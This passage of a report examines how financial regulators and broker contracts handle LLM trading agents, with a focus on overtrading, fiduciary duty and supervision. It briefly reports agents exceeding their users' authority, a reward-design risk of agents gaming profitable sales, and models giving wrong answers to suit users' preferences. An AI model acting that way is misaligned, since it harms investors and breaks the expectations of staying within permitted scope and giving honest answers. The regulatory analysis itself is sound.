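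Robinhood also offers a managed service through a subsidiary that is a registered adviser. Clients delegate full authority to the subsidiary, which can trade without notice or approval, and under the contract the account is not self-directed. If the subsidiary used an LLM to choose the trades, it would owe a fiduciary duty over them. Robinhood's position is that it would owe no such duty if an agent made the same trades in a self-directed account.

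### A numerical test for overtrading

Overtrading is the one retail mistake for which American regulators have numerical warning levels. They developed them for human brokers who earn commissions by trading too often in customers' accounts. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018), from the body that oversees American brokers, describes two ratios, which are normally expressed per year:

Turnover = total purchases ÷ average amount invested

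Cost-to-equity ratio = trading costs ÷ average value of the account after loans

This version of turnover counts only purchases, so buying and then selling $10,000 of shares counts once. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the account has to earn to break even.

| Account | Turnover | Cost-to-equity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Usual warning level | 6 | 20% |
| Excessive for clients with conservative aims | 3.21 | 8.7% |
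| Not excessive for wealthy, highly speculative clients | 9.6 | – |
| Customers of a broker named Flower | 16–33 | 69–176% |
| Customer of a broker named Krapf | 23 | 104% |

The client's aims and finances also matter, so the warning levels are not fixed limits. FINRA (2021) concluded that the costs Flower's customers bore made it virtually impossible for them to profit. ThinkAdvisor's *Rep Churned Senior Business Owner's Account, Violated Reg BI* (2024) reports that Krapf recommended only 58 trades in two and a half years, but they cost the customer $96,496. Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* describes FINRA's first case under Regulation Best Interest, in which a customer paid more than $54,000 for over 350 trades in an account that averaged less than $30,000.

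Suppose an agent manages an account that averages $10,000 over six months. It buys $150,000 of shares and sells about the same amount. Each order costs 0.10% of its value, mostly through the gap between buying and selling prices. The user also pays $30 a month for market data.

- Turnover is $150,000 ÷ $10,000, or 15 in six months and 30 a year. That is five times the warning level.
- Orders worth $300,000 cost $300, and the data costs $180. The total of $480 is 4.8% of the account in six months, or 9.6% a year. That is less than half the warning level.

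The two results conflict because the warning levels date from a time when trading costs were higher. A turnover of 6 produces a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% only if a purchase and sale together cost about 3.3%. At 0.20%, reaching that ratio takes a turnover of 100. The cost-to-equity ratio is the better guide to what the customer loses. A ratio of 9.6% would still be a concern if the customer were a cautious retiree, since the SEC has upheld a finding that 8.7% was excessive for conservative clients.

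The ratio can also miss costs that don't appear on a statement. If the broker charges no commission and an investigator counts only explicit fees, this account's ratio falls to 3.6%, all of it from data fees. But regulators don't always need to measure costs, because a pattern of buying and selling within short periods can be enough to establish excessive trading. Agents that reverse their trades within minutes, like some in AlphaForgeBench, would fit that pattern.

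An account can have a high ratio of fees to balance and still make a profit. Qwen did so in Alpha Arena's first season, when its annualized fees were roughly 355% of its starting balance. A human adviser who ran up such costs for an ordinary client would have to justify them, whatever the result.

Brokers who trade excessively usually do so for the commissions, a motive an LLM doesn't have. The lack of that motive would not protect a firm that recommended excessive trades. Regulators must prove intent to establish fraud, but not to establish that a series of recommended trades was excessive.

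The bigger obstacle is that the test applies only if someone other than the customer recommended the trades. The SEC said in a 1945 case that a broker can't be guilty of overtrading in an account where the customer initiates the transactions. Brokers treat an agent's orders as the customer's own, so the test doesn't apply to the accounts where agents are most free to overtrade. Users can still calculate both ratios themselves.

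### Keeping losers and raising the stakes

The disposition effect has no such warning level, and it would be difficult to prove as a breach of duty. An adviser can have good reasons to sell one winning share and keep one losing share. A client would need evidence of four things:

1. The adviser's AI realised a larger proportion of gains than of losses over many sales.
2. The purchase price caused the difference. Rerunning saved decisions with the purchase prices swapped could establish this.
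3. The habit cost the client money.
4. The firm failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring tests that had revealed the problem.

Most claims may fail on the third point. Given the gap in returns that Odean found, the habit would cost about $340 a year on a $10,000 holding, which is less than many lawyers would charge for an initial review of the case.

Brokers have to consider a customer's tax status as part of the customer's profile. Suppose a client needs cash and owns two shares with equal prospects, one with a $1,000 gain and the other with a $1,000 loss. At a tax rate of 15%, selling the winner creates a $150 bill, while selling the loser could save $150 on other gains. Part of that $300 difference is only timing, since the client may owe tax on the winner later. But a firm whose AI regularly sold winners first in taxable accounts would still need to explain why.

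Taking more risk after gains is easier to challenge, because suitability depends on how much risk the client can accept. If a client has agreed to hold no more than 60% in shares and the AI moves to 90% after a good month, the firm has a suitability problem whether the cause was a house-money effect, a news story or a software fault. If the AI moves from 40% to 55%, the client would have little to complain about, even if recent gains were the only reason. Borrowing also affects suitability. The SEC gives the example of a security that might suit a cautious client if bought with cash but not if bought with borrowed money.

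Investigators would have to separate the AI's choices from market movements. If shares make up 60% of an account and rise by 25% while the other holdings stay flat, they will make up about 65% without any trades. An adviser with a duty to monitor the account might still have to act on that increase, but it would not be evidence that the AI had chosen to take more risk.

### Can software be a fiduciary?

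The strongest argument for placing the duty only on firms is that a firm can compensate clients, pay fines and lose its licence after a breach, and software cannot. If a firm could name its model as the fiduciary, it might do so to escape liability. The Advisers Act also supports this view, since it applies to a "person", which it defines as a human being or a company.

Under this approach, a court also doesn't have to decide what a model intended. It can ask whether the firm tested and supervised the model with reasonable care. LexBlog points out that market manipulation is harder to handle. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent places and withdraws orders by itself.

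The best counterargument is that a fiduciary duty exists because one party trusts another with power over their affairs. The SEC describes the duty as requiring an adviser to "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". An agent that controls an account is in much the same position as a human manager, and makes choices that neither its developer nor the broker has seen in advance. If only firms can be fiduciaries and no firm accepts the role, users have no protection where the model has the most freedom. Lawmakers could treat the agent as a fiduciary and require its developer to insure it.

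The gap is real, but that proposal would close it mainly through insurance. Lawmakers could get the same result by making the developer or the broker responsible, without giving software its own legal status.

Whether an LLM can do what a fiduciary must do is a separate question. During the hearings that led to the Advisers Act, investment counsellors told Congress that their work depended on frequent personal contact and on judging each client's circumstances. An LLM can ask about those circumstances and remember the answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that leading models often gave wrong answers to suit a user's stated preferences. A firm that offered such a model as an adviser would need evidence that it had dealt with this problem.

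A bias in a model can breach an adviser's duty of care without breaching its duty of loyalty. A tendency to recommend Apple shares because they appear often in the training text is a failure of care. It becomes a conflict of interest if the firm earns more when clients buy Apple. Likewise, a registered adviser that profited from each trade and knew its AI traded too often could be in breach of both duties.

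### What user agreements say about losses

Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reviews the terms of five American platforms: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The article introduces its review with the case of Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by an OpenAI employee who had told it to "make no mistakes". In February 2026, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, which it reported was worth about $250,000.

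Some brokers' terms place responsibility on the customer, though the wording varies. Public makes customers responsible for deciding whether a strategy is suitable and for checking their instructions before an agent starts. Webull supplies its tools "as is" and accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions. Robinhood's European terms for cryptocurrency accounts, which were not written specifically for AI, let the company treat all orders as if the customer had placed or authorised them.

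The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when an American brokerage firm fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value, so it wouldn't compensate customers for an agent's mistake at a solvent broker.

Robinhood's contract with its testers put more of the risk on them than most such contracts do. Testers accepted that stopping the agent would not cancel orders already submitted, and that they might not see information the law requires a broker to display. They also took full responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. Robinhood excluded its liability for investment losses as far as the law allows and required disputes to go to arbitration. Its terms for ordinary customers may differ.

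These clauses are strongest where the company owes no duty over the trades. A registered adviser can't rely on them in the same way. Coinbase tells users of its registered adviser that it "cannot replace your judgment for your trades", which is a fair warning but doesn't cancel the company's fiduciary duty. In the SEC's view, an adviser can rarely, if ever, lawfully use a contract with a retail client that purports to remove liability the client has no power to waive. British rules also forbid firms from excluding the duties they owe clients under financial regulation.

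Even a client with a good case may have trouble recovering their losses. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages for bad advice. For damages, they generally have to rely on state law or the contract itself, often in arbitration. The agent's records would then be important evidence. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That comparison could show that an agent bought the wrong share, but it would be much less useful if the agent made 1,400 trades for a customer who had asked only for "good trades".

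## What do financial regulators expect of firms, and what have they done?

Financial regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have mostly told firms to apply existing rules to AI. They have added guidance on testing, supervision and records, and the SEC has fined firms that made false claims about their technology. Most of this guidance and enforcement concerns accuracy, fraud and keeping an agent within its authority, so an agent could pass nearly all the suggested checks and still overtrade.

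### What FINRA expects of American brokers

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), its main guidance on LLMs, creates no new requirements. It reminds brokers that FINRA's existing rules are "technology neutral" and apply to LLMs as they do to any other tool. Among these, Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system designed for its business, and Rule 2210 sets standards for what brokers tell the public, whether a person or a program writes it.

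FINRA adds that a broker should evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it, even if another company built the tool or added it to software the broker already had. So a broker whose chatbot promises customers a 20% return can't shift responsibility to the model's maker.

All of this applies to tools that the broker uses. The notice doesn't cover software that a customer connects to an account. FINRA published it almost two years before Robinhood let customers connect their own agents.

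FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, suggests that firms test a model's accuracy and reliability, store its prompts and outputs, and record which version they used and when. For agents, it suggests deciding where a person should review the work, tracking the agent's actions and restricting what it can do. FINRA describes these as steps firms "may wish to consider", so a broker that skips one hasn't broken a rule by doing so, but it might still find it hard to convince an examiner that its supervision was reasonable.

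Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeated the warnings in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post published on 27 January, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). He writes that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" and that their many steps of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. He also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors.

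An agent exceeds its authority if it buys $1,000 of a share when its user asked for $100, but probably not if it trades 100 times a day after its user asked it to "make money", because the user set no limit. The warning about rewards applies more closely to overtrading. If a developer rewarded an agent for each profitable sale, the agent could learn to sell winning shares quickly and keep losing ones.

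FINRA published its newest report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems, keeping detailed logs of their activity, and making clear who can shut them down. It also suggests giving them no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

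A broker that applied that last suggestion to every agent could not offer a trading agent. Yet in January Ruppert had listed "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore. FINRA may have been thinking mainly of agents that do a broker's internal work.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms, or roughly 800 of about 3,200, have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Most of them probably don't use it to trade, since summarising documents was the most common use in FINRA's 2025 report.

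### The SEC's abandoned proposal

The SEC came closest to a new rule in July 2023, when it proposed one on "predictive data analytics". The proposal covered technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour, from simple formulas to LLMs. Firms would have had to test this technology for conflicts of interest before using it and regularly afterwards. If using it put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to remove that effect rather than just disclose the conflict.

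The proposed rule could have exposed some overtrading. Suppose a broker earns money from each order and tests two versions of its agent. One places 10 trades a month and the other places 40, with no better return for the customer. If the broker had chosen the second version because it brought in more revenue, it would have had to correct the conflict. But under the proposal, a conflict existed only when a firm used technology that took the firm's interests into account. A model that tended to overtrade but had no information about the broker's revenue might have passed.

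Critics thought the proposal covered too much ordinary technology. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted in March 2024 to recommend changes, according to *Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a summary by the securities industry group SIFMA. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate the subject.

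### What SEC examiners look for

Without that rule, the SEC relies on its existing rules and on examiners, who inspect firms' records and procedures and publish their priorities each year. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carries a notice that the priorities have "no legal force or effect". They still matter to firms because examiners can refer what they find to the enforcement division, as Hunter (2026) points out in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*.

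For 2026, examiners planned four checks on advisers' automated tools, listed in ArentFox Schiff's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*:

- whether the firm's claims about the tools are fair and accurate
- whether the tools operate as the firm has told investors they do
- whether investment decisions fit investors' profiles
- whether the firm's controls keep its advice within the law

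Examiners would also assess how advisers monitor their use of AI, including in trading, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025).

The third check could catch an AI adviser that raises a cautious client's risk after a good month. It would be less likely to catch one that sells the client's winning investments before the losing ones, because the remaining portfolio could still fit the client's profile.

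A-Team Insight reports that the priorities for brokers also shifted towards market structure in 2026, after examiners gave significant weight in 2025 to mobile trading and the features apps use to engage customers. The shift matters for overtrading because alerts and other app features can encourage people to trade more often, and examiners looking at them might also have noticed agents that do the same.

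On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which include "super intelligence". Hunter explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use this term for what most people call artificial intelligence. The law firm MoFo, which Hunter cites, sees more emphasis on protection from AI-enabled attacks such as deepfakes, and less on what firms say about their own AI.

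Some of the general priorities are more useful against investor mistakes than the ones about AI. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will check whether the volatility and cost of an adviser's recommendations suit the client, and whether brokers consider costs when they make recommendations. An examiner could use either check to question an AI's recommendations if it recommended too many trades, but neither covers trades that a customer's own agent chooses.

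One binding SEC rule does apply to those trades. Since 2011, it has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be accidental duplicates. The rule could stop an agent from mistakenly ordering 10,000 shares instead of 10, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying and selling 10 shares all day, as long as the customer had the money.

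### Thirteen questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened to outside agents, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agentic trading. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July.

Several of the lawmakers' questions are about who is responsible. They asked whether a broker's obligations change when a customer uses a third-party agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether agents, or the people who control them, must act in the user's best interest. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible, so a clear answer from the SEC could change the customer's legal position more than any improvement in the model.

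Another question was whether the SEC had required or recommended specific safeguards, including approval procedures, transaction logs, and limits on account funding, position size and order size. None of the 13 questions is about how often agents trade or whether they treat winning and losing investments differently.

The lawmakers were more specific about herding, asking whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents with similar training data or goals would make similar trades and unsettle the market. DXRG's first fleet rushed into a single coin, which is some evidence that this can happen, although Hansen and Lee's models were less likely than professionals to copy earlier traders.

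*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no published reply from the SEC as of 13 August, two weeks after the deadline. The SEC could have replied privately, but brokers and their customers wouldn't learn from a private reply which rules apply.

### Penalties for false claims

The SEC has acted most directly against "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a product's AI does. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in total. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in an AI system that could predict successful companies, but it had not built such a system. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In October 2024, the adviser Rimar Capital and two individuals agreed to pay $310,000, partly over false claims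 about AI-driven trading.

These cases were about what the firms told people, so the SEC didn't have to show that any AI had traded badly. A firm that honestly described an agent that overtrades would not have faced the same charges.

Advertising rules could still help expose investor mistakes, because American advisers must have a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate the factual claims in their advertisements. If an adviser advertised that its AI "never holds on to losers out of emotion", an examiner could ask for evidence, and the firm would need something like a comparison of the proportions of gains and losses that the AI realises. A firm that advertised only "AI-powered investing" would not need that evidence.

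In a larger case, the investment manager Two Sigma agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties after the SEC found that it had known for years about weaknesses in its trading models without reasonably addressing them. An employee had made unauthorised changes to the models that improved some clients' returns and hurt others', and Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the clients who lost out. The models were not LLMs, but the case is good evidence that existing law can be applied to poor supervision of trading software. The SEC's case was stronger because Two Sigma was managing its clients' money and therefore owed them a duty over the trades.

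### Britain and the European Union

The FCA has said it doesn't plan to write extra rules for AI. It relies on two sets of binding rules, the Consumer Duty and a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their part of a firm. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has argued that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. The FCA also runs a voluntary programme, AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI systems with its support.

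In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that it said could expose consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much senior managers need to know about the AI systems they are responsible for.

A week later, the FCA announced a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. The Mills Review's scope includes agents that act for consumers and whether regulation needs to change as people delegate more decisions. It is therefore more relevant to a customer's own agent than most guidance, which focuses on firms' use of AI.

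The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gave firms more detailed expectations in May 2024. Its statement on AI in retail investment services explains how firms should apply MiFID II, the binding law, when they use AI. It covers tools that firms buy or build, and also chatbots such as ChatGPT that staff use with or without their managers' knowledge. ESMA expects firms to:

- test and monitor their systems, with particular care where AI affects the suitability of advice
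- train staff to question the output
- tell clients in clear language how AI contributes to investment decisions, and when they are talking to a chatbot
- keep records of the data and algorithms they use, how the system reaches decisions, and any changes over time

In March 2025, ESMA later warned investors themselves that public AI tools can give wrong or outdated information and don't have to act in the user's interest, and it advised people not to rely on them alone. This is sound advice for someone asking a chatbot which share to buy, but it would be less helpful to someone whose agent has accurate prices and trades on them too often.

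A less prominent EU rule is much more relevant to overtrading. The binding standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, require investment firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy automatically. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the firm's system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. These controls are meant to protect markets from runaway software, and the requirements apply to investment firms, not private customers. But a broker could offer its customers a similar control, such as a pause after 20 trades in a day.

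### Singapore, Australia and IOSCO

Singapore and Australia have set out more concrete expectations for how firms keep track of their models. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would list all their uses of AI, including agents, and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Firms would then match their testing, monitoring and human oversight to the risk. An agent that controls clients' money would presumably be rated much higher than a tool that summarises meetings.

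Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, published guidance on digital advice in 2016, before LLMs were available. It expects firms to have staff who understand the algorithm, to test it regularly and to suspend the service if they find an error likely to cause clients a loss. Firms should also be able to reconstruct changes to the algorithm over seven years. That could be difficult for a firm that uses another company's LLM, because that company may update or withdraw it. In 2024, ASIC reviewed how 23 firms used AI and found that nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias.

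IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, makes recommendations that its members can turn into rules. In 2021 it recommended that firms test AI in normal and stressed conditions, away from live markets, before using it, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. A stress test could show that an agent increases its leverage in a volatile market, but it could not show whether past gains caused the increase.

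### Would these checks reveal investor mistakes?

The table compares the main expectations with the three mistakes.

| Expectation | Overtrading | Selling winners and keeping losers | More risk after gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for false or outdated information | No | No | No |
| Have a person approve each order | If the person sees total costs | If the person also sees what the agent keeps | If the person compares risk over time |
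| Limit the size of orders or positions | No | No | Limits the harm, but may hide the pattern |
| Log prompts, outputs and model versions | If the log includes trades and costs | If it includes purchase prices and unsold holdings | If it includes past results and leverage |
| Check that decisions fit the client | If the costs are too high for the client | Rarely | If the risk exceeds what the client accepted |
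| Disclose the use of AI | No | No | No |

Size limits protect well against a single disastrous order but do little about many small ones. Suppose a broker caps an agent's orders at $500 in a $10,000 account. If the agent places 20 orders at that limit every trading day and each costs 0.10%, the customer pays $10 a day, or $2,520 over 252 trading days, which is about a quarter of the starting balance.

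Human approval can catch a strange order, but it works poorly for an agent that trades constantly. Qwen made 1,418 trades in one account during Alpha Arena's second contest. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take almost 12 hours. A person approving orders one at a time could also miss overtrading, because the evidence for it is the total number of trades.

Accuracy tests can miss all three mistakes because a model can have its facts right and still trade badly, as Zheng's models and DXRG's agents sometimes did.

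Logs are the most useful of these measures, especially if a firm follows FINRA's suggestion to store prompts and model versions, because the firm could then rerun old decisions to test whether its agent makes the same mistakes as retail investors. Regulators have asked for the records this test would need, but they haven't asked anyone to run it.

Brokers could check for overtrading by LLM agents without hiring an LLM expert. They already have each customer's orders, costs and account value, which are all they need to calculate the turnover and cost-to-equity ratios that FINRA uses for human brokers. A broker could warn a customer whose agent has spent 5% of the account on trading costs in three months, whatever the reason for the trades.

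### New rules or old ones?

Foster and Sherman argue that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible, and that AI developers have worked largely outside securities regulation even though their systems now make or enable investment decisions. They urge the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, and ask whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

FINRA and the FCA start from the view that existing rules can adapt to new technology. Atkins has taken a similar position on what companies tell shareholders about AI. Mondaq's *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as saying that investors can rely on "our current principles-based rules". He wasn't discussing trading agents, so the remark is only indirect evidence of what he would tell Foster and Sherman.

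Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, voted against the 2023 proposal and objected that it gave up on disclosure as a remedy for conflicts of interest. Another argument against the proposal is that a rule covering every program that guides an investor could discourage firms from offering useful tools, including ones that would dissuade a client from making a bad trade.

The existing rules work best when a firm gives the advice or manages the account, and the Two Sigma case suggests that the SEC can punish a manager that neglects its models. A rule written for LLMs would add little in those cases, although guidance on how to test LLMs for investor mistakes would help.

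The argument is weaker for a customer's own agent in a self-directed account. The protections against excessive recommendations don't apply there, so better enforcement can't help. Regulators would have to decide that a broker that invites agents onto its platform owes the customer more, even if only a running total of what the agent's trading has cost.
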